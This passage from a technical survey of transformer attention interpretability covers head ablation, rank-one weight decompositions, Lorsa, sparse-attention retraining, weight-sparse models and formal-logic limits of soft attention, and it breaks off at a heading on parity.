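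Perhaps 30% of the compensation involved no other head or feed-forward layer. Before computing its output, a model divides the residual-stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. A head that supports the correct token often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head normally does little.

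The 87% score also depends on how the circuit was tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing whole heads. Scores for the same circuit vary a lot with such choices.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for smaller units inside a head by applying singular value decomposition to every head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small. About 9% of the resulting directions were enough to reproduce the model's prediction on 77% of the sentences about two people. In head 9.6, a name mover, one direction separated names from verbs such as "went", and another responded to names in general. The largest direction responded almost entirely to the first token of the text, which suggests an attention sink. Ahmad and colleagues inferred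 these roles from the tokens that activated each direction, and say they have not yet established what each direction causes.

The singular directions need not match the features a head uses. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained toy models with known features, found that the two often match, and proved that they should under certain conditions. However, singular directions are at right angles to each other, so several features can line up with them only if those features are also nearly at right angles. Splitting heads one at a time also cannot reveal a behaviour that several heads share.

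### Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues ignored the boundaries between heads and split the weight matrices of a whole model. They trained the model themselves on ordinary text. It has 67 million parameters and four layers with six heads each. Their method writes each matrix as a sum of pieces plus a small remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

For an input vector x, a piece outputs (v_c · x) u_c, which is the vector u_c scaled by how far x points along v_c. Each piece has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

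There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method also requires that as few pieces as possible be necessary on any one token. A second network, trained alongside the pieces, gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. A piece with importance 1 must be kept, and one with importance 0 can be partly or wholly removed.

The other main requirement is that removing any combination of the unnecessary pieces must not change the model's output. If one piece adds 3 to an output score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed them together could class both as unnecessary. Removing only the first lowers the score by 3, which shows that the two pieces were cancelling each other.

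There are far too many combinations of removals to try them all, so training uses random ones along with some chosen by an adversary, a search procedure for finding the removals that damage the output most.

This also makes the method less likely to produce very specialised pieces. If it replaced one general piece with a hundred near-copies for different contexts, only one would be marked as necessary at a time. The adversary could leave the other 99 switched on, which would make the output far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which approximate feed-forward layers with features, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

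The decomposition studied in detail has about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 are necessary at any one position. Keeping only the necessary pieces gives a loss of 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cutoff for "necessary", compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had reached a loss in that range after about a tenth of its training, so the pieces don't capture a good deal of what it learned later.

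The method also falls short of its aim of making any combination of unnecessary pieces removable. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160, when the predictions bore little resemblance to the original model's. The researchers argue that complete robustness may not be desirable. They also saw signs that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, so pieces may have the same problem as polysemantic heads.

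### An attention score as a sum over pairs of pieces

A layer's query matrix is the query matrices of its heads stacked together, so a query piece, which reads one direction of the residual stream, can write to the queries of all six heads in different amounts. Key pieces can write to the heads' keys in the same way.

For one head, let u_c be the part of query piece c that belongs to that head, and let u′_e and v′_e be the corresponding vectors for key piece e. With rotary encoding, and leaving out the remainders, the attention score is

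sᵢⱼ = Σ_c Σ_e (v_c · xᵢ) (u_cᵀ Rʲ⁻ⁱ u′_e) (v′_e · xⱼ) / √d

The first factor is the activation of the query piece at the query token, and the last is the activation of the key piece at the key token. The middle factor is a fixed number for each pair of pieces, each head and each distance between the tokens, and it doesn't depend on the text. The second layer has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, so each of its scores is a sum of 720 terms.

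For example, suppose a query piece has an activation of 2 and a key piece has an activation of 1.5 at every earlier token. In one head, the middle factor is 2 at a distance of one token and −0.5 at a distance of ten. Before division by √d, the pair adds 6 to the previous token's score and −1.5 to the score of the token ten back. In a second head, the middle factors at those distances are 1 and 0, so the pair adds 3 and 0. The same pair makes both heads favour recent tokens, the first more strongly.

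This resembles QK attribution, but the pairs come from the weights rather than from features of the activations, and the middle factor directly shows how each pair's effect changes with distance.

### Attention to recent tokens

One head in the second layer looks like an ordinary previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token before. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token a good deal.

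The two largest pieces in the layer's query and key matrices seem to be responsible for this shared attention. The query piece is necessary on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, so the pair is active on almost any text. In most of the heads, the pair raises the scores of nearby tokens and either weakly affects or lowers the scores of more distant ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer's query pieces one at a time. Removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. No other removal visibly changed average attention. Removing the query piece also disabled every other pair that includes it, so they separately subtracted only this pair's contribution from the scores on individual prompts. This also made attention to recent tokens disappear across the heads.

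The heads do not appear to be copies of one another. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read from and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or less. One head can carry at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads that attend to the same token can carry more of its content than one could. This may be why several heads share previous-token attention, though the researchers consider their evidence for this explanation weak.

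These experiments show that the heads' attention to recent tokens has a common source in the weights, but not that the heads depend on each other, or how much worse the model's predictions would be without the pair. The method also favours shared pieces. If five heads each attended more to recent tokens and read the same direction to do so, five separate query pieces would add five to the count of necessary pieces on nearly every token, while a single shared piece would add only one.

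### Punctuation, "it is" and "there is"

The same query piece forms a second pair with a key piece for punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". This key piece is necessary on only 16% of tokens. The pair raises attention to such tokens in nearly every head, but the range varies by head. One head attends to them from many tokens away, two from a few tokens away, and another mostly when they are very recent.

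Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that knowing the last punctuation mark or bracket would help a model close a bracket or continue a list, but they did not trace what later layers do with this information. For this pair, they rely on interaction strengths and on attention patterns in example texts, without an ablation like the one for recent tokens.

The third behaviour depends more on the text. It involves a query piece that is active on most linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems", but is usually necessary only when the verb follows a word such as "it", "there" or "here". In "he was excited", the piece is active but makes no difference to the output.

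A query piece can affect attention only if a matching key piece is active at an earlier token. This query piece matches two key pieces strongly, one for "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together, the query and key pieces detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", which tend to be followed by different kinds of text from "he is".

The detector is crude. It responds to both "it is mine", where "it" refers to something, and "it is raining", where "it" refers to nothing. It can also link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This behaviour is much less widely shared than attention to recent tokens, since the interaction with "it" is strong in one head, weak in a second and almost absent from the other four.

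### Replacing a whole attention layer

Researchers also look for behaviours spread across heads by training a replacement for the attention layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). It uses thousands of small heads to imitate a layer, with only a few active at each token. The replacement for Qwen3-1.7B described earlier also uses Lorsa. The table compares Lorsa with two alternatives.

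| Method | What it learns | Where its attention weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | features of what the layer writes at a token | it has none, and works on the layer's finished output |
| Multi-token transcoder | features that move from one token to another | a fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns for each feature |
| Lorsa | small heads, each with one output direction | new QK circuits, each shared by a group of small heads |

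An attention-output autoencoder can isolate a behaviour that several heads share, because their outputs add up to a single vector. Kissane and colleagues used this method to find features for induction and for short-range and long-range context in models with up to 2 billion parameters. But the autoencoder's input is only the sum, so it cannot be used to explain why the heads attended where they did.

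Jermyn and colleagues studied an 18-layer model with multi-token transcoders, which add information about where each feature came from. They found a feature that attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one of the original heads. At the same accuracy, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and more of them linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The size of the gap and the less readable features suggest that many behaviours involve more than one head, although a version with fewer options could hardly have done better.

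Behaviours may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the values of all the heads in layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. Any method that replaces one layer at a time would miss such behaviours or split them.

He et al. used Lorsa to replace the 32 heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 small ones, of which 128 are active at a time. Because Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, researchers can investigate why a small head attends to a token. For the prompt "36+62=", three small heads carried information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

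Groups of Lorsa's small heads share a QK circuit, so the heads are not fully independent. The results became much worse when He and colleagues gave the QK circuits fewer dimensions. Most of the small heads never became active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that far fewer heads stay inactive when training starts from directions that the original heads use. He and colleagues also looked for small heads that compose across layers, as previous-token and induction heads do, but found none.

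All three replacements use units with rank-one outputs. Like a neuron, each unit writes in one fixed direction, and only the strength of its output varies. An ordinary induction head can copy almost any token, whereas Lorsa has separate units for repeating "you", last names and abbreviations. Luger and colleagues argue that copying might be better understood as one behaviour with many output directions. Features that use the same mixture of heads can be grouped afterwards, as Jermyn and colleagues did, but someone then has to decide which features belong to the same behaviour.

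Bushnaq and colleagues also use rank-one pieces, but they have separate pieces for the QK and OV circuits, so a single query–key pair still accounts for attention to recent tokens, whatever information the heads carry. That information is spread over many of the 226 value pieces the layer uses.

### Whether these are cases of attention superposition

Researchers disagree about whether anyone has observed attention superposition in a real language model. Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic reported "significant evidence" of it. A study by He and colleagues found that about 25% of their small heads corresponded to parts of several original heads. But in May 2026, the day before Bushnaq and colleagues published the web version of their study, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that they suspected attention superposition was real but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

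Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an example. Luger and colleagues want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear in a few heads viewed together. They would also accept a behaviour hidden in the weak responses of many heads whose strong responses seem to mean something else.

By the first standard, attention to recent tokens doesn't qualify, because anyone who plotted the strongest of these heads would call it a previous-token head and be mostly right. Lorsa's unit for repeating "you" doesn't qualify either. It is split almost equally between two heads, but both are recognisable induction heads.

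The second standard is closer to what Bushnaq and colleagues found. Some heads attend to recent tokens or punctuation only moderately, and more prominent behaviours could hide this. But they did not establish what else those heads do, or whether their strong responses would mislead someone who studied the heads one at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention superposition" for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over. They do not apply the term to their own result, and five heads that share one computation would not meet that definition.

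The transcoder results are harder to reconcile with Luger and colleagues' caution because they suggest that sharing is common. But they are averages over many features, and a better fit across a whole layer does not identify a particular behaviour to check. Luger and colleagues can therefore accept these results and still say that nobody has confirmed a specific case of sharing.

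## A language model retrained to attend to few tokens

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing language models further so that each head attends to very few tokens, while the models predict almost as well as before. Lorsa, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged and imitates an attention layer with simpler parts.

They illustrate the idea with two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. In the ordinary one, attention is scattered over the whole input. They trained the other with a penalty on attention. In that model, each digit of the answer attends in the first layer to the digits that are added to produce it, and in the second layer to the carry, if there is one.

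### Gates on attention links

Each pair of a query token and a key token in a head forms a link. Softmax gives every visible token some weight, so a penalty on the weights would only make them small, and small weights can still carry information. Draye and colleagues therefore gave each link a gate, gᵢⱼ, which is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). During training, the gate opens at random with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

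probability that gᵢⱼ = 1 is σ(qᵢ · kⱼ),  output at i = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The gates use the head's existing queries and keys, so they add no parameters, and they don't rescale the remaining weights. In the "Maria hurt herself" example, the weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the gate to "Maria" is open, the head writes 0.67 times the value vector of "Maria". If all three are closed, it writes nothing.

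Gates can separate tokens to which softmax gives fairly similar weights. In a head with queries and keys of 64 numbers each, dot products of 6 and −6 give scores of 0.75 and −0.75, and softmax gives the first token about 4.5 times the weight of the second. But the gate to the first token opens 99.8% of the time, and the gate to the second opens 0.2% of the time. Lowering all of a query token's dot products by the same amount leaves the softmax weights unchanged but makes the gates less likely to open.

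Training minimises the expected number of open links, on condition that the model's loss stays at or below a target τ. In practice, it minimises

Σ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) + λ (loss − τ)

and adjusts λ along the way. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and accuracy counts for more. When the loss is below it, λ falls and closing links counts for more. Draye and colleagues also rewarded the model for matching the original's predictions.

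| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, which allow perplexity to rise by about 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo, so retraining made their predictions slightly less accurate. In GPT-2, the average head has fewer than ten open links in a 64-token text, and most tokens receive no information through it. In a preliminary test on longer texts, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with about 0.4% of its links open found a hidden fact 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

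Attention sinks also largely disappeared. In the original GPT-2, attention to the start token stayed high through the later layers, while in the retrained model it was close to zero from layer 5 onwards. This fits the account of sinks as a way for heads to do nothing, because a gate that can discard any weight softmax assigns makes a sink unnecessary.

### Smaller circuits

To find the circuit for a task, Draye and colleagues measured how much each head mattered on its own. They kept the top-ranked heads and froze the rest, adding heads until the circuit accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to repeat a string of letters, the circuit had 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the retrained one. Those nine had clean induction patterns, in which each token attended to one earlier position at a fixed distance.

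They also tested sentences like the one about Mary and John and completing a range of years, and in OLMo they tested the documentation of a Python function. Across tasks, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

We would expect a large drop in links, since the retrained GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open links overall. The drop in heads is more informative, but the method may exaggerate it. Ranking heads one at a time works badly when other heads make up for a missing one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. A better search might therefore find a circuit of fewer than 61 heads in the original model.

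### From "large" to "small"

Draye and colleagues also trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced how features influenced each other on the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*. Features for size, active at "large", fed directly into the output score for "small". In the retrained model, five links in late layers, all from the final position to "large", carried 80% of this influence, compared with more than forty heads in the original.

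The open links show that information moves from "large" to the end of the prompt, but explaining why the heads attend to that word still required features. According to Draye and colleagues, the queries depend mainly on features for text in quotation marks, and the keys on features for size and for opposition. This is inconsistent with the study's own list of top features for one of the five heads, which places the size and opposition features on the query side. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "opposite" features were on the query side.

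Draye and colleagues also needed features to explain what the heads copy. They conclude that the OV circuits turn the representation of "large" into that of "small". Their evidence is attribution with the attention patterns held fixed, which is weaker than changing the features and seeing whether the answer changes. The features are also grouped loosely; one in the "opposite" group responds mostly to the word "wider".

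Sparse attention cut the time to analyse one prompt from several hours to several minutes, because the researchers could skip closed links, which have no influence. Over ten prompts, the retrained model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the influence of one feature on another.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained a model's weight matrices rather than its attention. They trained transformers from scratch on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. They kept fewer and fewer entries over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

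Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first feed-forward layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Researchers can read this head's QK and OV circuits directly from the weights, without a dictionary of features.

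A model with sparse weights can still spread its attention over many tokens. Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One of its heads has a query close to zero, so it attends almost equally to every token. The head's value is large at opening brackets, so its output is roughly the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A later head compares this output with a threshold. A plot of the first head's nearly uniform attention weights would not show that it measures nesting.

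This circuit can fail on long lists, because the same number of opening brackets makes up a smaller share of the tokens. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens gives a share of 0.2, and a flat list with 1 in 10 gives 0.1. But a nested list with 2 in 40 gives only 0.05, less than the short flat list. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would misclassify long nested lists.

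The main drawback of these models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. A researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

Many of the remaining weights are also hard to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from feed-forward layers and had a language model describe the contexts where each removal changed the predictions. The descriptions held up reliably on new text for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. They did not test attention weight matrices this way.

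### Which half of a head is hard to read

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, argues that the attention map is already legible, because anyone can plot it and see where a head attends. The opaque half, on this view, is the value, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. Oskin's design therefore leaves queries and keys alone and passes each value through a sigmoid:

vⱼ = σ(W_V xⱼ)

Every entry of the value is then between 0 and 1 and can act as a detector for some property of the token. The output matrix W_O stays unconstrained. In an earlier design, Oskin tied each head's output to words in the vocabulary, but the heads collapsed to a constant output that reflected only how common each word was.

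A sigmoid alone doesn't make an entry readable, so Oskin added two penalties in training. One pushes entries towards 0. The other, v(1 − v), is largest at ½ and pushes entries towards 0 or 1. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, later identified a flaw in the second penalty. For an entry with mean μ, its average over tokens is

μ(1 − μ) − variance

A detector that is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of ½ and a variance of ¼, so its penalty is zero. An entry stuck at 0 also has a penalty of zero, although it detects nothing, and training often produced such dead entries. Oskin therefore required a minimum variance.

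In the first study's 125-million-parameter models, 38% to 62% of value entries, depending on the design and the penalties, varied with the text and were usually close to 0 or 1. One such entry responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", but only about half had a clear meaning. Most designs predicted text about as well as an ordinary model, but giving every head plain sigmoid values raised perplexity on one test from 109 to 146 with both penalties, and to 190 with only the first. Oskin trained each model only once, so small differences between designs are weak evidence that one is better than another.

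Oskin and Draye and colleagues disagree partly because they want to learn different things from an attention pattern. A plot shows where one head attends. Draye and colleagues wanted to know which heads carry a given piece of information, and in an ordinary model dozens may carry it at once. Neither design explains why a head attends where it does. Oskin's heads still have ordinary queries and keys, so even a head with perfectly labelled values could attend from "gleam" to a line break for no visible reason. The "large" example suggests that where heads attend and what they copy are both hard to interpret, since explaining both required features.

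A sparse attention pattern still links positions rather than words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) found that in text classifiers, an input word was only weakly related to the internal vector at its position, whether or not attention was sparse. So a head with an open link to "large" may not be copying information about that word.

### What a sparse model reveals about the original

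Draye and colleagues tested whether the retrained GPT-2 had kept the original's important links and dropped the rest, in which case its circuits would also describe the original. They used the sentences about two people and the ranges of years. The most important heads in the two models overlapped by 40–50%. They also compared each retrained head's open links with the same number of the largest weights in the corresponding original head. These overlapped by 5–10%, versus 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

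Both figures are hard to interpret. Draye and colleagues do not say how many heads they compared, and the overlap expected by chance depends on that number. Two random sets of 10 of GPT-2's 144 heads would overlap by about 7%, but two random sets of 60 would overlap by about 42%. The figure for links may understate the similarity, because many of the original's largest weights fall on the attention sink, which the retrained model mostly lacks. Still, the results give little support to the idea that retraining merely uncovers an existing circuit. Draye and colleagues say that retraining reorganises the computation and that preserving the original circuit was not their goal.

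Two models can be similarly accurate on familiar text and still behave differently on other text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets and then made one layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring token. The simplified models behaved like the originals except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the simplified models did slightly better, so someone who studied only those would have overestimated the originals.

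A circuit can misrepresent the sparse model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found serious faults in how Gao and colleagues extract them. Their method searches for a small set of parts that performs a task when everything else is frozen. One of Drori's models chose "he" or "she" using a head that attended strongly from the end of a sentence to a person's name. In the extracted circuit, the same head attended equally to all tokens, but the circuit still worked because the values it kept were large only at names.

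The search also found a circuit of about 30 parts for the nonsense task of writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Drori attributes this to the extraction method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Draye and colleagues rank parts by their measured effect instead of searching for a set that scores well, which makes this kind of error less likely.

Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that a sparse model can reveal something about an ordinary, dense one. They trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They then changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A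 similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Bridges directly test whether the two models correspond, but Gao and colleagues report only these two cases, both in a four-layer model.

Ordinary models of similar ability, which had no bridges to the sparse one, had the same weakness with long lists. They may also average over brackets, although they could do badly on long lists for other reasons. Even so, the sparse circuit had led to a correct prediction about models whose own circuits nobody had examined.

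## Parity, maximum and counting: which logic soft attention can express

The bracket circuit in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model fails on long lists because an average measures the share of tokens, not their number. Theorists have studied such limits for attention in general. They treat a transformer as a device that reads a string of symbols and answers yes or no, and ask which questions it could answer correctly for strings of every length. Three tasks illustrate the results: deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s (parity), finding the largest item in a list (maximum), and deciding whether a string has more a's than b's (majority, a simple form of counting).

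In this work, reading attention as logic means finding a logic whose sentences can state the questions that a given kind of transformer can answer. Such a result covers all transformers of that kind, but it doesn't identify the sentence that matches a particular trained model, and that sentence could be far too long to read.

### Hard and soft attention

Softmax is awkward to analyse because of its exponentials, so many theorists replace it with a simpler rule. Single-token hard attention puts all the weight on one highest-scoring token and breaks ties by choosing either the leftmost or the rightmost. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among all tokens tied for the highest score. For three tokens with scores of 2, 2 and 1, the weights are:

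| Rule | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token, leftmost | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single token, rightmost | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average-hard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues) describes average-hard attention as the limit of softmax as the temperature θ approaches zero. The temperature divides every score before softmax. At θ = 0.1, the scores in the example become 20, 20 and 10, and the third token's weight falls from 0.16 to about 0.00002.

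### Logic over strings

First-order logic describes a string in terms of its positions. The sentence ∃i a(i) means that some position i holds an a. Sentences can also use "and", "or", "not", "for every position" and comparisons of order. For example, ∃i ∃j (i < j ∧ a(i) ∧ b(j)) means that some a comes before some b.

Temporal logic drops the variables and treats the string as a series of moments. Each statement is true or false at each position, much as a transformer layer computes a vector at each position. "Past a" is true at any position with an earlier a. In the string abb, it is false at the first token and true at the other two. A stronger operator, "since", also constrains the tokens in between. "b since #" is true at a position if there is an earlier # and every token between that # and the position is a b.

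### Which logic matches which attention

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved that transformers with single-token hard attention recognize exactly the languages that temporal logic can define. Their transformers have no positional encoding, and a strict mask lets each token attend only to earlier tokens. Heads that break ties by choosing the rightmost token are enough. The proof uses a Boolean version of RASP, a small programming language modeled on attention.

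In this field, a language is a set of strings. The star-free languages in the title are those that a pattern can describe using "or", "not" and "followed by", but without the star, which means "repeat any number of times". The set ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free, because these are the strings that start with a, end with b and never contain aa or bb. The set of strings with an even number of a's is not star-free, so these transformers can't compute parity.

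Small changes to the assumptions change the result. If tokens can also attend to themselves, as in ordinary transformers, the hard-attention models cannot tell the strings ab and aab apart. A suitable positional encoding lets them check whether a string of a's has even length.

The rule for ties also affects what a transformer can express. If a head gives every earlier token the same score, it attends to the previous token when ties go to the right and to the first token when they go to the left. With leftmost ties, no other choice of scores would single out the previous token at every position. In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers with only leftmost ties have the same expressive power as a weaker temporal logic, in which "past" is the only operator. That logic can express "some earlier token is an a" but not "the previous token is an a".

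Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, proved that softmax matches the weaker logic too if the transformer has strict masking, no positional encoding and a fixed number of bits for every number. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give an intuition for this limit. As such a transformer reads a text, it adds keys and values to a store and never removes any, so it behaves like a machine that can never return to a state it has left. Such a machine can't compute parity, because that requires switching back and forth between "odd" and "even".

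Transformers can express more if their bits of precision grow in number with the length of the text. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that every transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the length has an equivalent sentence in first-order logic with majority, which adds the phrase "for at least half of all positions". For example, the sentence "at least half the tokens are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a" describes strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The logic is an upper limit on what these transformers can express, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many of its sentences match no transformer.

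| Attention | Precision | Logic | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token, rightmost | unlimited | temporal logic with "since" | Yang and colleagues |
| Single token, leftmost | fixed | temporal logic with only "past" | Jerad and colleagues |
| Softmax | fixed | temporal logic with only "past" | Li and Cotterell |
| Softmax | grows with the logarithm of the length | at most first-order logic with majority | Merrill and Sabharwal |

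The exact matches in the first three rows are for transformers without positional encodings, so they don't carry over directly to most language models. For example, the past-only logic cannot describe previous-token heads, which are common in real models. Rotary encoding gives a head another way to find the previous token. Jerad and colleagues suggest that encodings that favour recent tokens may work well partly because they help softmax imitate attention that breaks ties in favour of the rightmost token.

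### Why precision matters so much

A computer rounds very small attention weights to zero. If it rounds every weight below 0.0005 to zero, at most 2,000 tokens can keep nonzero weights, because the weights sum to one. If a head spreads its attention equally over 3,000 tokens, every weight rounds to zero and so does the head's output.

This is a problem even for the statement "some earlier token is an a". The obvious method, a head that attends equally to all earlier a's and outputs 1 if there are any, fails once there are too many a's.

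Li and Cotterell solved this with a second layer. To see how, suppose that at most one token can have a nonzero weight, and take the string abbaba:

| | a | b | b | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head finds an earlier a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token is an a, and the first head found one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head finds a token marked in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
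| Either head succeeds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails at the last two tokens, because two a's come before each of them and both weights round to zero. A feed-forward layer marks the a's where the first head still worked. There are never more marked tokens than a head can attend to, so the second head can always find them, and the last row is correct at every position.

Li and Cotterell also showed the converse, that the logic can describe any such transformer. The rounding leaves each head's average with only a limited number of nonzero terms, so a sentence of the logic can cover all the possible cases.

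In most number formats, a text would have to be very long before equal attention weights rounded to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal put the limit at about 100 million tokens for float16, but only about 2,000 for an 8-bit format.

Li and Cotterell also trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They used 12 languages, with 15 training runs for each. At least one run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages that the past-only logic can define, but no run did on any of the other seven. For example, the models could learn to check how a string begins, but reached at most 64.8% when they had to check how it ends. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 100% in at least one run on every language.

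The experiments match the theory closely, but rounding can't explain why. The models used 32-bit numbers, and the strings were short enough for a head to attend equally to every token. Training must have favoured solutions the logic can express for some other reason. The boundary may also be less sharp in other setups. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2020 study in which transformers learned to recognise strings of a's, then b's, then c's, in equal numbers, which fixed-precision softmax shouldn't be able to do at every length.

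Rounding can even let a transformer recognise patterns that it could not recognise with exact arithmetic. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied the original two-part design, without positional encodings. With fixed-precision numbers, such a transformer can recognise "exactly five a's" but not "more a's than b's". With unlimited precision, it can recognise the second but not the first. An exact average depends only on the proportions of the tokens, so five a's among ten tokens give the same average as ten among twenty. With rounded addition, the result can depend on more than the proportions. In one small number format, for example, 1 + 4 + 5 gives 10 when added in that order, but 8 when 4 and 5 are added first, because 9 rounds to 8.

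### Counting with averages

C-RASP is a small programming language for describing what softmax transformers can do by counting. Its central operation returns the number of positions up to the current one where some condition holds, and a program can then compare such counts. The program for majority is:

A(i) = number of positions j ≤ i with an a

B(i) = number of positions j ≤ i with a b

answer at i: A(i) > B(i)

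A head can make this comparison without computing either count. Suppose it attends equally to every token, with a value of 1 for each a and −1 for each b. Its output is then (A − B) / i, which is positive when there are more a's. The output is 1/9 for five a's and four b's, but only 1/1001 for 501 a's and 500 b's, so longer strings need finer precision. According to Ahvonen and colleagues, another group has shown that transformers that round everywhere except inside attention match the past-only logic with counting added.

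Theorists now use C-RASP mainly to predict length generalisation, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that an idealised learner will generalise to longer strings if the task has a C-RASP program. Its experiments used regular languages, which finite-state machines can recognise. Transformers can express all the languages tested, but the trained models generalised to longer strings on only some of them, consistent with which ones have a C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard tool for studying softmax models that generate text.

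The idealised learner trains on ever longer strings without end, so the guarantee gives no length that would be enough. Henry and colleagues derived sufficient lengths for fixed-precision transformers, also for an idealised learner. Below a certain length, which depends on the task, training strings may not distinguish the right rule from a wrong one, however many there are. Just above that length, strings that distinguish them are so rare that training on slightly longer strings can exponentially reduce the number needed.

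### Parity: possible but not learned

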